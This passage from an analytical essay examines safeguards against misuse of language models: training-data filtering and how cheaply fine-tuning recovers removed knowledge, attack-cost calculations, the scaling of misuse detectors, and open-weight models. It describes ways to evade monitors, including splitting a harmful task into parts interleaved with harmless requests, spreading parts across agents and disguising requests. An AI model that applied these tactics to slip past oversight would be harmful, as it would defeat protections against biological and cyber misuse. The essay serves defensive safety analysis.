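error after s steps = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

A, s₀ and α are constants that make the curve fit. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model reached any given error. Then:

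compute ratio = (steps to reach the other model's final error) / (steps to reach the ordinary model's final error)

The filtered and GRAM models stayed close to the ordinary model on general text and virology at every size. Their compute ratios on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, so the gap between the retained and removed subjects widened.

Although the ratio fell, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out on Anthropic's alignment blog. To see how both can be true, take invented values of 0.1 for α and zero for s₀. The compute ratio is then the ordinary model's error divided by the filtered model's error, raised to the tenth power.

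| Size | Ordinary model's error | Filtered model's error | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.72 |
| Large | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.42 |

The large filtered model is further behind an unfiltered model of the same size than the small filtered model is. But it still predicts text on the filtered subject better than the small unfiltered model, which trained on that subject.

The ratio shows whether filtering still works in larger models. The danger depends more on a model's absolute capability, since an attacker can use whatever the model can do, regardless of how much better an unfiltered version would be. But prediction error is a crude measure of danger. Roland and colleagues suspect that when a small model improves on a specialised subject, most of the improvement is in language generally, which a filtered model learns too. Some of the larger models' lower error on cybersecurity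 papers may therefore come from better general language ability rather than knowledge of hacking.

Recovery also became relatively harder as models grew. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens for each removed subject, and the larger models stayed further behind the ordinary ones. However, the attack was also relatively weaker on larger models, because it used about 22 percent as much text as the smallest ordinary model had read on the subject, but only 0.2 percent as much as the largest had. The result is encouraging if dangerous text is scarce, because the same collection leaves a larger model further behind its ordinary counterpart. It doesn't show how much text an attacker would need for a full recovery.

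The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each. At 5 billion weights, a change in the training procedure also raised GRAM's virology score above the trend, so model size doesn't explain all of its gap there. The filtered model's score did not jump in this way.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did measure full recovery. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, filtering medicine out of the training data as a stand-in for a dangerous subject while trying to keep biology. They tested removing whole documents and removing only the medical tokens within each document, and both methods worked better in larger models. At the largest size, an ordinary model could predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of the computing, and as well as the token-filtered model with less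 than a seven-thousandth.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the ordinary model. Whichever method had removed the subject, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining computing. Unlearning weakened fastest as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, a model treated with RMU recovered with one-thirteenth as much text as the token-filtered model and two-thirds as much as the document-filtered model. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents, so its wide margin over circuit breakers may not hold for every subject and rival method.

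These findings are compatible with GRAM's. As models grow, training on a fixed amount of text restores less of the removed capability, but the compute needed to restore all of it grows more slowly than the compute needed to train the model.

### What a safeguard has to cost to break

Even a safeguard that works well in large models may only buy time. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* probably cost about $200 in computing, or roughly $6 an hour for each of the two chips. Suppose a developer wants breaking a safeguard to cost more than $10,000 for the next three years, while other protections are put in place. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of r each year, breaking the safeguard today has to cost at least

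$10,000 × r³.

Better hardware alone might give r = 1.4, which makes the threshold about $27,000. Better methods could also cut the computation needed to a third each year, the rate *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated for running models. That would make r = 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and raise the threshold to about $740,000.

How much a larger model helps depends on how the cost of an attack grows with size. The simplest assumption is a power law:

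C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

Breaking the safeguard on a model with N weights costs C = C₀(N/N₀)^k, where C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ weights. If the attacker needs the same number of tokens at any size, only the computation per token grows, and k is 1. If the number of tokens also grows in proportion to the model's size, k is 2. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so k could be below 1.

Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, the cost has to rise about 3,700-fold to reach $740,000. A model with 70 billion weights is ten times as large, so 10^k has to equal 3,700, which makes k about 3.6. With 700 billion weights, 100^k has to equal 3,700, and k is about 1.8. The table adds a faster rate, based on a best guess of tenfold software progress a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

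| Yearly fall in cost | Cost to break needed today | k needed at 70 billion weights | k needed at 700 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware only) | $27,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 4.2-fold | $740,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 14-fold | $27 million | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that k is below 2. They increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the computing needed for pretraining grew roughly as N², and the computing needed for full recovery grew more slowly. If k is below 2, a model with 70 billion weights would miss the target at every rate in the table, while one with 700 billion might meet it at the two slower rates.

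*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much training it takes to correct unwanted behaviour in models of different sizes. The computing needed scaled with model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for false answers, 0.48 for risky dispositions and 1.01 for removing a trigger the defender already knew, though the last figure is very uncertain. If restoring a capability is similar, k may be 1 or less. Teaching a model facts it has never seen could well take more computing.

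A safeguard that was more expensive to break would lower the required value of k. If breaking it cost $10,000 at 7 billion weights, that would be 50 times the figure for *Deep Ignorance*. At the 4.2-fold rate, k would then need to be only 1.9 at 70 billion weights and 0.9 at 700 billion.

An attacker also never has to pay more to break a safeguard than to train an equivalent model without one. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the longest attack used. At the same price per token, training one from scratch would cost about $360,000, so no safeguard on a model of that size could reach the $740,000 threshold.

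Most of these inputs are guesses. The $10,000 budget and the three years are arbitrary, and someone who can equip a laboratory could probably pay more. The $200 covers only computing, not collecting suitable texts, which O'Brien and colleagues thought could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and it didn't buy a full recovery. But Rosati and colleagues' experiment suggests a better-prepared attacker could recover as much with less computing. The upper limit on k comes from medicine in models with under 2 billion weights, and the power law may not hold over a hundredfold range.

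The rate of progress is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's 80 percent range for software progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests 60-fold. Past rates may also understate current progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, though larger training runs could explain part of the acceleration.

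The estimates of software progress from Epoch AI and MIRI concern the computing needed to train a new model to a given level. This progress lowers the ceiling directly, but it applies only partly to fine-tuning weights that are already public, because processing a token with the same weights will take about as much computation next year as now. The attack gets cheaper through better hardware, better data and better attack methods, and nobody knows how fast the data and methods improve. For a published safeguard, 1.4 is therefore a firmer figure than 4.2.

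### What changes for detection

Cheaper computing helps a developer who screens traffic as well as the people trying to get past the screening.

Screening takes a smaller share of total computing as models grow. In a standard design, a layer that produces d activations per token has about 12d² weights and takes about 24d² operations per token to run. A probe that reads the layer adds 2d operations, or about 1/(12d) of the layer's computing. That is about 0.002 percent when d is 4,096, and it halves each time d doubles. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs 4 percent as much computing per token as a model that uses 100 billion, and 0.4 percent as much as one that uses a trillion.

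But if a classifier stays small while the model it guards grows, the gap in capability between them widens, and attackers can exploit that gap by disguising their requests. Wybitul attributes the gap to the need to check answers without keeping users waiting. A developer can narrow it by letting the classifier grow with the model, but this gives up the computing saved by keeping the classifier small.

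Building detectors from better models helps mostly by reducing false alarms. In Waibl and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised about half as many false alarms as Sonnet 4.5, and the 14-billion-weight version of Ministral, a small general-purpose model, raised a third as many as the 3-billion version. Fewer false alarms let the developer make the detector more sensitive without blocking more harmless requests. The smaller Ministral was already among the best at spotting plainly harmful content, so the gap in ability may matter mainly for disguised requests.

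Sometimes a monitor fails because its instructions don't specify what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models on a task in which a 20-line program could find every violation by checking for a mismatch. The models averaged 60.9 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. The more capable models did no better, though with only nine models the test could have missed a modest effect. Once the researchers told the models what to compare, they scored at least 99.7 percent. Developers can give such instructions only for dangers somebody has foreseen.

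*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), by contrast, predicts that detection gets worse beyond a certain model size, because larger models tend to smooth over the anomalies a detector should notice. In its experiments, detection worked best at an intermediate size. Some of those experiments used Pythia, a family of research models, and it is unclear whether the result applies to classifiers that a company has trained for detection.

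Longer tasks are probably the bigger problem. As models become able to work alone for hours, a detector has to judge a long series of actions instead of one answer. In one of Pramod and colleagues' tests, the attacker splits a harmful task into parts and alternates them with unrelated harmless requests. An attacker can also send the parts to different tools or agents, so that none handles the whole task. A capable agent may infer the goal from the first few parts and start on it before the rest arrive, which gives the detector less evidence. The detector's best chance is to catch a harmful action, such as collecting passwords, that the agent typically has to perform several steps before it finishes.

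Long tasks also multiply false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 0.05 percent of exchanges and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless task of 1,000 exchanges at least once is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

In practice, false alarms cluster. Most long tasks would trigger none, but tasks on sensitive subjects would trigger several, so a service that stops a task at the first flag would be hard to use for those subjects.

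Splitting a harmful task into smaller steps works less well against capability removal than against misuse detection, because a model that lacks a skill lacks it at every step. But the long tasks that worry developers most are cyberattacks, and hacking is the hardest capability to remove without damaging useful ones.

### Rebuilding what is missing

A stronger model may be able to work out missing facts from related ones, or learn them from documents. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could already use such facts when the prompt included a summary of them. Larger models can handle far more text, and can search for it themselves when they run as agents.

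In a discussion of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, someone asked whether GRAM remains useful once models can learn dangerous material from documents that a user supplies. The reply was that it does on a hosted model, because the developer can monitor those documents. Using them also costs more, since the model may have to process millions of tokens of virology before it can help.

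If users supply the missing knowledge as documents, a detector can help, because a stack of virology papers is easier to recognise than a user's intentions. Detection is harder when the model derives the missing facts itself, since the prompt may contain nothing suspicious. The developer would then have to catch the derivation in the model's written reasoning or the result in its answer. If the weights are published, nobody is monitoring, and filtering the training data protects only until models become good at working out what was removed.

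Filtering doesn't seem to interfere with monitoring. Rathi and Radford trained probes on their filtered models and found them only slightly worse at recognising medical text than probes on ordinary models, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The probes were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who wants to allow vaccine research but block work on making viruses more dangerous might need a separate, subject-specific classifier.

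Stronger models make detection harder in a similar way. A user can leave more of a dangerous request unsaid and rely on the model to fill it in. The prompt then contains less evidence of misuse, so checking the answer becomes more important.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. An attacker stopped by one company's defences can turn to a model like this. Disabling a capability or detecting its misuse can therefore only deny attackers what the guarded model can do and the best unguarded model can't. If open-weight models trail by eight months and have no effective safeguards, even a perfect defence on the leading model keeps a new capability from attackers for only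 about eight months.

An attacker's cost is roughly

min(cost of a jailbreak, cost of breaking an open-weight model's safeguards, cost of training a new model),

where all three lead to the same capability. Raising a cost that is not the lowest changes nothing. A developer who carefully filters an open-weight model's training data therefore achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model without filtering. And if software progress is fast and spreads easily, the third cost falls too. Epoch AI describes a future in which novices can afford to train a dangerous model themselves shortly after the leading developers build one.

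A delay of a few months helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders can use the guarded model during that time to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic expects biological defences to take years, so a few months may achieve little there, and it matters more whether the developers of open-weight models filter their training data.

Governments could try to lengthen the delay. Amodei has called for tighter controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. These measures would probably also protect Anthropic from competition, an effect Amodei acknowledged an outright ban on Chinese open models would have. Disabling and detection may both slow the spread of dangerous capabilities through distillation, because developers can't train another model on answers the first one never gives. But they can still train on the published research, and once an open-weight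 model has learned the capability, no other company's detector can stop people from using it.
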